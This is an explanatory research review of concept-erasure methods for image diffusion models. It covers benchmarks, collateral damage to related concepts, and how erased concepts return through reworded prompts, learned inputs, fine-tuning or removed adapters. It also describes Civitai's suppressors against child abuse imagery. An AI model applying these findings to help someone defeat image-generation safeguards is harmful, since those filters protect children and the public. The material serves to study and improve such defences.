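A higher score means that the picture fits the text better. For an erased concept, researchers often treat a low score as success. Fuchi and Takagi calculated the scores below after erasing the Eiffel Tower, with ten images per prompt:

| Method | Eiffel Tower | Tokyo Tower | Triumphal arch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.256 | 0.283 | 0.286 |
| UCE | 0.213 | 0.241 | 0.284 |
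| Fuchi and Takagi | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.281 |
| SPM | 0.190 | 0.277 | 0.283 |
| ESD-x | 0.111 | 0.177 | 0.274 |

The method with the lowest score for the target usually counts as the best, and ESD's score for the Eiffel Tower is by far the lowest. But its score for Tokyo Tower also fell by 0.106, almost three quarters of the drop for the Eiffel Tower, and its pictures for the Eiffel Tower prompt were unrelated to it. For the same prompt, UCE produced pictures of Paris without the tower, and Fuchi and Takagi's method produced pictures of a different tower. These pictures score higher than ESD's because they still partly match the words "Eiffel Tower", even though the Eiffel Tower is missing from all three methods' pictures.

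Fuchi and Takagi therefore reject the CLIP score as a measure of erasure. They argue that the edited model should be compared with one retrained from scratch without any pictures of the target. Such a model might well draw an ordinary tower, and its CLIP score would be the value to aim for. Nobody knows that value, because retraining costs too much and the data used to train CLIP isn't public. They object to FID and LPIPS on similar grounds, since studies often use these to measure distance from the original model, which also makes mistakes.

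In their table, the original model scored higher for Tokyo Tower than for the Eiffel Tower, although it draws Tokyo Tower with the wrong shape. Scores for different concepts are evidently not on a common scale, so only changes within a column mean much.

SPM beats Fuchi and Takagi's method in all three columns. It lowered the target's score by 0.066 and Tokyo Tower's by only 0.006. Fuchi and Takagi criticize SPM because its pictures, like ESD's, were unrelated to the prompt, an argument that also suits them because their method scored worse. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a usable picture of Paris will prefer another tower to an unrelated image, while an operator who only wants the target gone may not care.

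### Prompts that describe or imply the target

A method that learns from a concept's name may change little besides how the model responds to that name. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that differently worded prompts with a related meaning can bring back an erased concept. Adding reference images to the training can cover more of the concept, but may also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose.

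Erasing a whole category is hard. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, SPM, MACE, UCE, RECE (a successor to UCE) and AdvUnlearn, which trains against prompts designed to recover the target. The 5,056 test prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", combined 79 everyday objects in 11 categories with sizes, colours and materials. Each method was tested with four images per prompt.

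After each method had erased "vehicle", the researchers asked for particular vehicles, such as cars. CLIP still recognised a vehicle in 91.6% to 95.4% of the images, compared with 95.7% for the original model. In seven of the 11 categories, the rate was at least 81% with every method. Suppression worked best for kitchen items and indoor objects, where the rate fell to between 57% and 66%. In the researchers' example, every method stopped the model from drawing "food", but the model still drew a large pizza in each case.

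An SPM adapter trained to suppress "vehicle" may have a weaker effect on the prompt "a red car". The prompt doesn't contain the word "vehicle", so the adapter's gate may open only partway, and its training on "vehicle" doesn't require it to change the response to "car" as much.

Adding an adjective to a prompt can bring back the target. In one example, every method stopped the model from drawing "a bird" but not "a red bird". Across all prompts that named a target or one of its variants, the target appeared in 23% to 34% of images. It appeared more often when the wording was further from the text used for erasure. Saha and colleagues reduced the problem by erasing variants such as "red couch" and "large couch" one after another. Erasing them all at once worked less well, and the models still drew couches after all 63 variants had been erased.

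Suppression can also be weaker when prompts are translated. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in English and five other European languages. When concept ablation was used to remove celebrities, 2.2% of images from English prompts still showed the person, compared with 12.8% from translated prompts. Most other rates were lower for translated prompts, partly because the original model also produced the targets less often when the prompt wasn't in English.

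### Damage to related concepts

Researchers check for damage by counting how often the model can still draw things it was supposed to keep. The result depends on which things they test. A model that was supposed to keep Tokyo Tower but can no longer draw it may still draw cats perfectly, so testing only cats would miss the damage. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) looks for damage among similar-looking concepts, similar artistic styles, pairs that people commonly name together, and categories and their members.

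Saha and colleagues found extensive damage. They also tested whether a word describing the target moves to something else in the picture. For example, they erased "bench" and then asked for a wooden bench and a bird. In some images the bench was gone and the bird was made of wood. The table gives the share of images, in percent, in which CLIP recognised each thing:

| Method | Target and its variants | Concepts to keep | Target's attribute on the other object |
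|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

The original model already put the attribute on the wrong object in about a third of images, and erasure raised that share by 17 to 26 percentage points. This may be because attention moves to the remaining object. In the attention maps, the attention for "wooden" shifted to the bird once the bench was erased.

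These results are much worse than those the methods' developers reported. In MACE's own test on ten common kinds of object, CLIP recognised the nine kept kinds in 97.4% of images, compared with 55.5% for the kept concepts here. Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts, since a small red metallic chair is harder to draw than a chair. SPM preserved other concepts much better than ESD in its developers' tests, but it has no such advantage here. These disagreements are a good reason to test methods under identical conditions, as *eval-unlearn* (2026) does with a shared test program, nine metrics and a public leaderboard.

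Moon and colleagues checked whether erasing a concept damaged the model's ability to draw the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to it. They found, for example, that erasing Pikachu can also erase bananas, which are also yellow. The original model drew a banana in eight of ten images. After Pikachu's removal, this fell to six with UCE, four with MACE, two with ESD and one with Receler, which trains an adapter. In a sample picture, the model edited with MACE drew a banana in the wrong colour.

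Their benchmark tests the removal of 33 targets, with about 10,000 prompts for each. The table shows the results for ten fictional characters and other intellectual property. One of the methods, Selective Amnesia, adapts a technique for training models on new tasks without losing old ones. ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, scores how well a picture fits its prompt. Here it scores pictures from ordinary captions.

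| Method | Target found (%) | Related concepts drawn (%) | FID | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3 | 57.8 | 13.2 | 0.172 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 34.9 | 52.5 | 15.9 | 0.089 |
| Concept ablation | 33.0 | 55.2 | 13.2 | 0.130 |
| ESD | 4.7 | 32.9 | 14.0 | −0.011 |
| UCE | 3.4 | 50.3 | 14.1 | 0.184 |
| Selective Amnesia | 16.3 | 19.9 | 26.3 | −0.028 |
| Receler | 2.6 | 37.1 | 16.3 | 0.026 |
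| MACE | 5.0 | 38.3 | 13.0 | −0.007 |

A vision-language model checked the images for the targets. In a separate test on Disney characters, its accuracy was 83.2%. It found the target in only 2.6% of Receler's images, so it can't have raised many false alarms there. Its errors may therefore be mostly missed targets, in which case the true rates are somewhat higher than those in the table.

UCE looks best here, but it did much worse elsewhere. Artists' styles were still recognisable in 36.3% of images, down from 63.8% originally, and unsafe content barely fell, from 64.7% to 60.3%. Over all categories, UCE ranked sixth of seven at removing the target. It still had the best average rank over nine measures, because it did little damage and ran in under a minute. An average rank can therefore put a method first even though it often fails to remove the target.

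Removing an object can also damage styles. In UnlearnCanvas, eight of nine methods made styles less recognisable by a larger margin than other objects when they removed an object. After ESD, the classifier recognised the requested style in only 44.2% of images. The exception was SalUn, which trains only the weights that matter most for the target and replaces the target with a random concept. After SalUn, the classifier recognised the requested style in 99.6% of images and other objects in 96.4%, and the target was removed in 86.9%.

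Removing concepts one after another can suddenly damage a model's ability to generate the concepts it should keep. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues removed six styles in sequence, UCE's average accuracy on everything it was meant to keep fell from 81.4% to 29.4% when the second style was removed. With several methods, styles removed early became partly recognisable again later.

### Measuring image quality

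FID is the usual measure of general quality. A network converts two sets of pictures, such as generated images and real photographs, into lists of features. With μ₁ and μ₂ for the average features of each set and Σ₁ and Σ₂ for their covariances, which describe how the features vary together,

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. FID is zero if the averages and covariances match exactly. It compares whole collections, so it can't tell whether any particular picture fits its prompt. If a model swapped the pictures for "a cat" and "a lighthouse", its FID would stay the same.

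Judging erasure by FID alone can hide the harm it does. In MACE's results for fictional characters, FID improved slightly, from 13.2 to 13.0, but ImageReward fell from 0.172 to −0.007 and the share of related concepts the model could draw fell by a third.

FID also depends on which reference pictures are used. Moon and colleagues also calculated it against the original model's images, which measures change rather than quality. Concept ablation stayed closer to the original model, scoring 3.2 to MACE's 4.6, but MACE was slightly closer to real photographs. In *SDErasure*, Miao, Fang and colleagues report that their method lowers FID from 9.51 to 6.74. They also say that erased models often produce strange-looking pictures when a prompt names the target, a problem that FID on unrelated prompts would not reveal.

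For prompts that name the target, Moon and colleagues had a language model list everything else in the prompt and a vision-language model check whether each item appeared in the image. If a prompt asks for Pikachu beside a red bicycle, the image should still show the bicycle. When the targets were fictional characters, 56.6% of the other items appeared in the original model's images, compared with 61.3% after concept ablation and 51.4% after Receler. The share may have risen after concept ablation because a picture without Pikachu has more room for the bicycle.

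Human judges can assess all of this at once, including whether the replacement makes sense, but they are slow and expensive. Models such as ImageReward and HPSv2 predict human preferences, so a pleasing picture can score well even if it has lost a detail the user needed.

### Harm from harmless parts

Harmless concepts can combine into an unwanted picture, such as one of children drinking wine. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, target such combinations while trying to keep the model able to draw children and wine separately. Blocking one phrase isn't enough, because a picture of boys drinking beer has the same theme.

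Their method, COGFD, has a language model list equivalent combinations and a second one check the list. It then trains the image model with the loss

L = α · exp(−D(combination)) + (1 − α) · exp(Σ D(part))

D measures how far the noise predictions for a text have moved from the original model's in the early drawing steps, when the layout forms. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The first term falls as the predictions for the combination change, and the second rises if the predictions for its parts change. The first term can't fall below zero, so it avoids the unlimited loss of training backward.

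Nie and colleagues tested the method on pairs such as a cat in a sketch style, and trained each model until a classifier recognised neither the object nor the style in pictures of the pair. They then asked for the same object in other styles. The classifier recognised the object in 98.8% of images from the original model, 93.7% with COGFD, 87.3% with UCE and 47.5% with ESD. When they asked for the same style with other objects, it recognised the style in 92.2% of images with COGFD, 73.1% with UCE and 41.1% with ESD. ESD did even worse in UnlearnCanvas's version of this test, where only 14.7% of the objects and 4.9% of the styles were still recognised.

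A larger study suggests that the problem grows as models improve. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used 5,851 prompts that combine 51 pairs of concepts, such as a syringe and white powder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided the harmful result 58.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1.6% for FLUX.1. The older model scored higher because it was less able to follow the prompt, and it drew both concepts in only 48.6% of images. When it did draw both, it avoided the harmful meaning 14.7% of the time.

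The figure for FLUX.1 partly reflects how the test was built, because the researchers kept only prompts for which FLUX.1 had already drawn both concepts and reviewers had confirmed the intended meaning. The trend across the other models depends less on this selection. The researchers also tried nine ways of suppressing such pairs in SDXL, including negative prompts, ESD, UCE and COGFD. These helped only locally and could damage harmless pictures.

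### Newer and faster models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.x. Ziv and Sharif tested ESD, UCE and EraseAnything on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, and compared the slow versions with fast ones that need only four steps. SD3.5 Turbo is the official fast version of SD3.5 Large, and the researchers made FLUX SCFM themselves from FLUX Dev. They used 1,000 prompts that tend to produce nudity. The table gives the percentage of images that the stricter detector flagged:

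| Model | Steps | No erasure | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 | 24.3 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
| SD3.5 Turbo | 4 | 32.3 | 15.0 | 29.9 | 22.5 |
| FLUX Dev | 50 | 25.6 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 21.1 |
| FLUX SCFM | 4 | 32.8 | 8.4 | 16.3 | 27.8 |

Every fast model produced more flagged images than its slow counterpart, with or without erasure, so part of the gap after erasure comes from the higher starting point. UCE removed 24% of flagged images in SD3.5 Large and 30% in SD3.5 Turbo, while EraseAnything's share fell from 39% to 7%. Tests on violent content gave similar results.

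ESD's basic approach carries over to current architectures, at least in slow models, where it removed two thirds to three quarters of the flagged images. It also did better in all four models than EraseAnything, which was designed for this type of model. UCE's weakness with unsafe content carries over as well. The newer models' ability to follow prompts makes harmful combinations a bigger problem. Ziv and Sharif measured general quality but not whether related concepts survived, so it remains unknown whether erasing Pikachu from Flux would also make it worse at generating bananas.

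There are two proposed reasons why fast models are harder to change. First, ESD pushes predictions along the difference between the prediction for the target prompt and the one for empty text, e(target) − e(empty). Training a fast model builds guidance into its predictions for prompts but not for empty text, which distorts this difference. The directions in SD3.5 Turbo and SD3.5 Large had a similarity of only 0.30, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Second, SD3.5 Turbo was about twice as sensitive to small changes in its weights or latents. The weight changes needed for speed and for erasure were almost at right angles, so the two don't seem to conflict directly.

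Loading an adapter trained on the slow model into the fast one worked better than training EraseAnything on the fast model, but it requires access to the slow model. Ziv and Sharif's method, DICE, needs only the fast one. It trains a low-rank adapter with ESD's target, an extra loss that reduces attention to the target's tokens, and another that keeps predictions close to the fast model's own. It trains on finished pictures mixed with random amounts of noise instead of half-finished latents. On SD3.5 Turbo, DICE reduced the share of images flagged by one detector from 32.3% to 3.2%, but the other detector still flagged 43.1%. Quality fell slightly (HPSv2 went from 0.287 to 0.283).

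## Whether a suppressed concept is gone or only hidden

A model that no longer draws the Eiffel Tower on request may have lost the ability to draw it, or may only have stopped connecting the name with the picture. Counting how often the tower appears in its images can't distinguish the two. If the ability is still there, it may come back when someone later changes the model.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* calls these cases destruction-based removal and guidance-based avoidance. Bayes' rule helps to separate them. The probability that a model draws a picture x for a prompt c is proportional to

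p(x) · p(c | x)

where p(x) is the probability of drawing x without any prompt, and p(c | x) measures how well the prompt fits the picture. Avoidance lowers the second factor for pictures of the tower, so the prompt no longer leads there. Removal lowers the first, so the model hardly ever draws the tower, whatever the prompt. A real method may do some of both.

### Looking for what remains

The paper tests seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and the styles of three artists. The tests include a search for learned inputs that bring the erased concept back, since such inputs have worked against early erasure methods. Other tests give the model a visual hint. In one of these, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and the erased model finishes the picture. Another test makes the generation process more random, in case the erased model avoids the concept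 only along its usual path.

The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the target concept. The last column shows the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts, also as a percentage. STEREO alternates between searching for inputs that bring the target back and erasing it again.

| Method | Plain prompt | Learned input | Finishing after 10 steps | More random drawing | Unrelated concepts |
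|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

With plain prompts, all seven methods look successful. The other tests suggest that UCE and both versions of ESD work by avoidance, and gradient ascent by removal. Results for task vectors and STEREO were mixed. STEREO resisted learned inputs, but the target often returned when the original model had run the first ten steps. The task-vector model could still recognisably fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

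The images the models produced in place of the target fit this division. As gradient ascent or a task vector grew stronger, the images tended to settle on one neighbouring concept, as if the prompt still directed generation toward the target but the model could no longer produce it. ESD's replacements were more varied and resembled images generated without a prompt.

The last column shows that the three methods that removed the target most thoroughly also did the most damage elsewhere, and a model that draws everything worse will draw the target worse too. The paper also compares the erased models only with the original, not with one that never learned the concept. After ten steps, the outline of a church may already be in the latent, and a model that can draw other buildings might complete it without having learned churches, so some of the recovered images may reflect general drawing ability.

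### Training a concept back in

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested permanence more directly by training erased models a little further. They used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried two ways of restoring them. One reverses ESD's objective, so that training moves the model's predictions toward the concept. The other is ordinary DreamBooth training on pictures of it. A classifier's average accuracy on the ten objects, in percent, was:

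| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

On average, reversed training completely undid ESD. Liu and Zhang timed ESD and its reversal on one of the objects, a cassette player, and each took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Reversed training also restored styles. The average CLIP score for five painters fell from 0.219 to 0.093 after ESD and returned to 0.217 after the reversal.

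Liu and Zhang conclude that the concepts had stayed in the model in suppressed form. Their experiment shows that erasure is easy to reverse, but it is weaker evidence that the concepts remained. DreamBooth supplies new pictures of the object and can train a model to generate objects that were absent from its earlier training. The reversed objective, as written in the paper, takes its target predictions from the original model, which can still generate the concept, although elsewhere the paper describes these signals as coming from the erased model. Distinguishing revival from new learning would require comparing how quickly the model relearns an erased object with how quickly it learns a new one.

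### Return after unrelated training

If a suppressed concept returns after the model is trained on pictures that don't show it, that is better evidence that something remained. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that this happens often, and they call it concept resurgence. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on pictures of ten others. In a separate experiment, they erased cars, ships and birds, then trained on things like trout, bees and roses.

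For most methods the additional training used a low-rank adapter. For UCE they trained all the weights, because an adapter had brought nothing back. The table shows how often the erased concepts were recognisable, in percent, for five of the seven methods tested:

| Method | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after more training | Objects, after erasure | Objects, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
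| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The additional pictures in the celebrity test also showed famous faces, so they were not entirely unrelated to the erased celebrities. ESD tends to damage faces in general when it erases many people, and the new portraits may simply repair that damage. This would fit the paper's finding that resurgence after ESD increased with the number of erased concepts. The object results are harder to explain this way, because roses and trout have little in common with cars. A third test, with Iron Man as the target, showed a smaller effect. He reappeared in 10% of images after ESD and 37% after EraseDiff, but never after UCE.

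An erased object occasionally appeared when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in a picture of an airplane. This happened in less than 1% of 2,000 prompts with every method.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain resurgence with a simplified linear model. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction. If these directions overlap with those that encode the erased concept, new training also pushes on the concept. In the notation used earlier, the part of the gradient that falls in the concept's directions is at least

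2σₜ√γ

where σₜ is the share of noise at step t and γ measures the overlap. The resulting change to the weights in those directions is at least

2σₜ√γ / (αₜ²λ + σₜ²)

where λ is the largest variance of the new training pictures along the concept's directions. Take αₜ = 0.8, σₜ = 0.6 and a small overlap of γ = 0.01. With λ = 1, the change is at least 0.12. With λ = 0.1, it is at least 0.28. A weak push can therefore have a large effect if the new pictures hardly vary in the directions that matter for the erased concept, because little else in the training holds those weights in place.

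The paper concludes that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable, but its formula doesn't fully support this. γ is the smallest overlap among all the directions of the new training, so if even one direction is at right angles to the concept, γ is zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any resurgence. The formula also assumes a linear model, and real image models are far from linear.

A concept erased with UCE can be easy to restore on purpose but unlikely to return by accident. The tests with learned inputs and half-drawn pictures suggest that UCE mostly hides a concept, and DreamBooth restored many of the objects it had erased. Yet further training on other subjects had almost no effect on the erasure. UCE maps the target's name directly to something broader, such as "a celebrity", and Suriyakumar and colleagues think this direct mapping makes the erasure robust. Training on other celebrities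 creates little need to change that mapping.

### Teaching a concept the model never had

Even completely removing a concept would not prevent a model from relearning it, according to Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from training data that includes adult sexual content, so that a model can't combine the two. Because researchers can't test this on the illegal material itself, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in, which likewise combines a filtered concept (children) with one that stays in the data (glasses).

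They trained models with Stable Diffusion 1.x's architecture from scratch on two image collections, with and without filtering, and asked people to judge the results. The best of more than 20 automatic detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children in one collection but wrongly flagged 35% of the other pictures. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but no more than 12 attempts were needed for a 95% chance of success. Further training removed nearly all of the remaining protection. Filtering also made one model worse at drawing playgrounds and led both filtered models to draw older women for the prompt "mother".

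To see what a perfect filter could achieve, Creţu and colleagues tested Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that could not have been in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data because it appeared in November 2022, after the model was trained. Prompts alone, including 20 detailed descriptions, never produced it. After the researchers trained low-rank adapters on pictures of it, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped, so they repeated the test with the name's letters scrambled and got 85 of 100.

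One cartoon character is a narrow test, and a model that knows cats already has most of what it needs to draw this one. A concept with fewer familiar parts might take more training. But the result refutes the idea that a concept can't return if the model has never seen it. It also fills a gap in Liu and Zhang's experiment. Models learn new concepts easily, so relearning an erased one easily doesn't prove that it was hidden.

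### What this means for adapters

Erasing a concept with an adapter can't be more permanent than filtering it perfectly out of the training data. If a small adapter can teach a model a concept it never knew, another can restore one that was erased, however thoroughly. Liu and Zhang describe this as a paradox, since research on personalising image models keeps producing better tools for undoing erasure. Thorough removal can still make a concept less likely to return by accident, and it may make deliberately restoring the concept harder.

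SPM and GLoCE leave the original weights unchanged, so the concept is certainly still there. MACE merges its adapters into the weights, so a user can't switch them off, but later training can weaken them. When Suriyakumar and colleagues trained new adapters on a model erased with MACE, the erased celebrities partly returned. They did not test the more common case, in which a user downloads an adapter trained on the original model and loads it into an erased one. Such an adapter also changes weights that the erasure depends on, so it could bring the target back in the same way.

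### Training for robustness

Newer methods try to make suppression hold up against inputs designed to defeat it. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), short for text encoder alignment, changes only the text encoder. A language model writes prompts that contain the target concept and matching anchor prompts that leave it out. A small network called a discriminator then learns to tell the encoded prompts apart, while the text encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. If the image network receives the same kind of input in both cases, it has no signal to draw the target. A second loss term keeps the anchor prompts' encodings close to the originals.

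Farashah and colleagues support this idea with a bound:

R(target) ≤ R(anchor) + ½d

R is the probability that a prompt of the given kind produces the target. The distance d is twice the largest difference between the rates at which any classifier in a certain class flags target prompts and anchor prompts. If the best classifier flags 90% of target prompts and 20% of anchor prompts, ½d is 0.7, and the bound guarantees little. If it flags 15% and 10%, ½d is only 0.05. But the guarantee covers the average over a collection of prompts, so a single unusual prompt could still produce the target. Training also uses one small discriminator, which may miss differences that a better classifier would find.

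TEA trains in about five seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 15 hours for AdvUnlearn, an earlier method of robustness training. On three collections of prompts designed to get past safeguards against nudity, TEA reduced the average success rate from 92.6% to 1.1%. The rate was 32.6% with ESD and 82.8% with SPM. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA reduced the rate from 42.8% to 7.5%. The altered encoders also worked in Flux without further training, where the rate fell from 66.2% to 24.5%. In some of the remaining Flux cases, the detector had wrongly flagged people who were clothed.

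TEA also affects images it isn't meant to change. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it lowered the CLIP score for how well images match ordinary captions from 31.5 to 30.7. After it erased ten celebrities, fewer than 1% of their pictures were recognisable, but recognition of 100 other people also fell, from 89.8% to 82.6%. When it targeted Van Gogh's style, pictures in other artists' styles changed almost half as much as those in his (an LPIPS of 0.18 compared with 0.40). UCE changed the other artists' pictures by only 0.05, but it also changed those in Van Gogh's style less, by 0.25.

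TEA leaves the image network exactly as it was, so the ability to draw the target must still be there. VisualErase, by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, tries to remove that ability. It trains on pairs of pictures, such as a painting by Van Gogh and a realistic version of the same scene. The program adds noise to the latent of the painting, z(source), and trains the network to arrive at the latent of the realistic version, z(edited). The noise prediction that leads there in one jump is

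e* = ε + (αₜ / σₜ) · [z(source) − z(edited)]

Where the two pictures are the same, the bracket is zero and the network learns to predict the true noise ε, as in ordinary training. Where they differ, the extra term trains it to remove the target's features as noise. For example, if αₜ = 0.8, σₜ = 0.6 and ε = 0.3, and a value is 1 in the painting and 0.4 in the edited picture, the network learns to predict 0.3 + 1.33 × 0.6 = 1.1.

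The program applies this target both with the painting's caption and with empty text. When Xiang and colleagues trained with captions only, a test that works without any text still recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases. Training with only empty text reduced this to 2%, and training with both reduced it to zero. Using both also worsened FID from 14.0 in the original model to 22.0, so the method adds a loss term that preserves the original model's predictions for the edited pictures. This brought FID back to 14.7.

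The table compares methods for erasing Van Gogh's style. It gives the share of images with a recognisable style, in percent, for plain prompts, for the most successful of six tests that search for text inputs, and for the test without text:

| Method | Plain prompts | Worst text-based test | Test without text | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 76 | 96 | 76 | 14.0 |
| SPM | 42 | 88 | 74 | 14.0 |
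| MACE | 4 | 56 | 72 | 12.4 |
| ESD | 2 | 32 | 60 | 14.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 44 | 68 | 14.1 |
| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 | 15.8 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 |

SPM changed other concepts the least in its developers' tests, but it is the easiest to get around in these tests. AdvUnlearn's result supports the suspicion about TEA, because AdvUnlearn also works on the text encoder, and Van Gogh's style appeared in the test without text almost as often as with the original model. The zeros for VisualErase are impressive but rest on small samples. If each test covers 50 cases, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

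VisualErase needs suitable pictures of the target and a way to edit the target out of them. Xiang and colleagues made 1,000 pairs from 100 pictures for Van Gogh and 50 pairs for one celebrity. Training for Van Gogh took 14 minutes on an H100 graphics processor, about half as long as STEREO took. The main comparison measures general image quality, so it would not show whether the model had become worse at producing the styles of related painters such as Monet.

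Neither method has been shown to withstand further training. All the tests of VisualErase search for inputs or starting points without changing the weights. Farashah and colleagues explicitly do not consider people who modify the weights, and they leave resistance to relearning to future work.

### Hosted models

The user of a hosted model can send prompts and receive pictures, but can't remove an adapter, open its gate or retrain the model. So it may not matter much here whether the concept is gone, as long as no prompt brings it back. The operator can also combine an adapter with steering, prompt checks and a filter on the finished picture, and can replace any of them when someone finds a weakness.

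What the operator can promise is a low failure rate on the prompts tested so far. Low rates add up over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

TEA fails on an average of 1.1% of prompts designed to defeat it, which implies about a 68% chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts. This estimate is rough because failures cluster in certain prompts. An operator can limit the number of attempts and close accounts, but Creţu and colleagues warn that determined people can open several.

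Some hosted services let customers train the model on their own pictures. The operator still controls the procedure and can inspect the pictures and the results, but the model can relearn a suppressed concept, as described above. The operator's own updates can have the same effect. Fine-tuning a model for better portraits, for example, may bring back an erased concept without the operator noticing, so the operator needs to repeat its tests after every update.

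### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model decides which parts of it to run. If a separate adapter suppresses the concept, the user can leave the adapter out. They can also leave out negative embeddings, guidance methods and image filters. A changed text encoder offers little more protection when the original is public, as CLIP is, because the user can put the original back.

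Suppression merged into the image network's weights is harder to discard, but further training can still undo it. For this reason, Creţu and colleagues conclude that even filtering the training data does not protect open-weight models against people who want the concept. If the developer has already published a version without the suppression, copies of it will stay in circulation.

The developer of an open-weight model can therefore make promises only about the model as supplied. Someone who runs it unchanged is less likely to generate the target concept, especially by accident, which is useful when most users never wanted it. The suppression may fail as soon as a user fine-tunes the model, even for a harmless purpose. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer whose safeguard failed is then responsible, or the user who didn't know that fine-tuning could affect it.

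## How hosting platforms use learned suppressors

Civitai is a website where people share image models, adapters and embeddings. Users can download the files or run many of them on the site's own generator. The company has used learned embeddings since December 2023 and SPMs since 2024 to stop the generator from producing child sexual abuse imagery.

This is harder than removing the Eiffel Tower because the site has allowed sexual images of adults and innocent drawings of children, but not sexual images of children. Removing a model's ability to depict either sexual content or children would also block pictures that the site permits.

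### Embeddings added to users' prompts

In December 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that executives at OctoML, whose servers ran Civitai's generator, had said that some of the images it produced "could be categorized as child pornography". According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, Civitai introduced an embedding called Civitai Safe Helper (Minor), or "safe_neg", on 5 December, the day the investigation appeared. The generator adds the embedding whenever it detects a mature theme or keyword in a prompt, and users can't switch it off.

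Civitai has used at least three such embeddings. *InjectableResource*, a third-party copy of the files, lists "safe_neg" and "civit_nsfw" as negative embeddings and "safe_pos" as a positive one. A positive embedding goes into the prompt itself and steers the image toward what it represents, presumably adults in this case. "civit_nsfw" may be the original Civitai Safe Helper, which users could add for less explicit results.

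Adding "safe_neg" only to mature prompts suits a ban on a combination of concepts. The embedding is never added to a prompt for a school play, so it can't spoil the picture. But it does nothing if the program fails to recognise a prompt as mature.

On its page, Civitai claimed only that the embedding prevents the model from generating children, or steers it away from doing so as far as the technology allows. This qualification is consistent with evidence that negative prompts often fail to remove an unwanted object.

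404 Media reported that Civitai had applied the embedding to more than 1.4 million images by the evening of 5 December. This figure measures how often the trigger fired, but not how many of those images would otherwise have shown a child. Some users were puzzled by the unfamiliar embedding attached to their pictures. The embedding also makes pictures harder to reproduce, because someone who copies only the visible prompt to another program will get a different result.

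That week, Civitai also began blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, though 404 Media found that the site still generated sexual images of other celebrities. OctoML added its own filter for explicit images and then ended its contract with Civitai. Because these changes all came in the same week, even a large fall in abusive images would not have shown what the embedding contributed.

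### Semi-permeable membranes

In April 2024, Civitai announced that it had developed SPMs, which it said could "disable an AI model's ability to generate harmful content" without compromising quality. The underlying method is the gated rank-one adapter that Lyu and colleagues published in December 2023.

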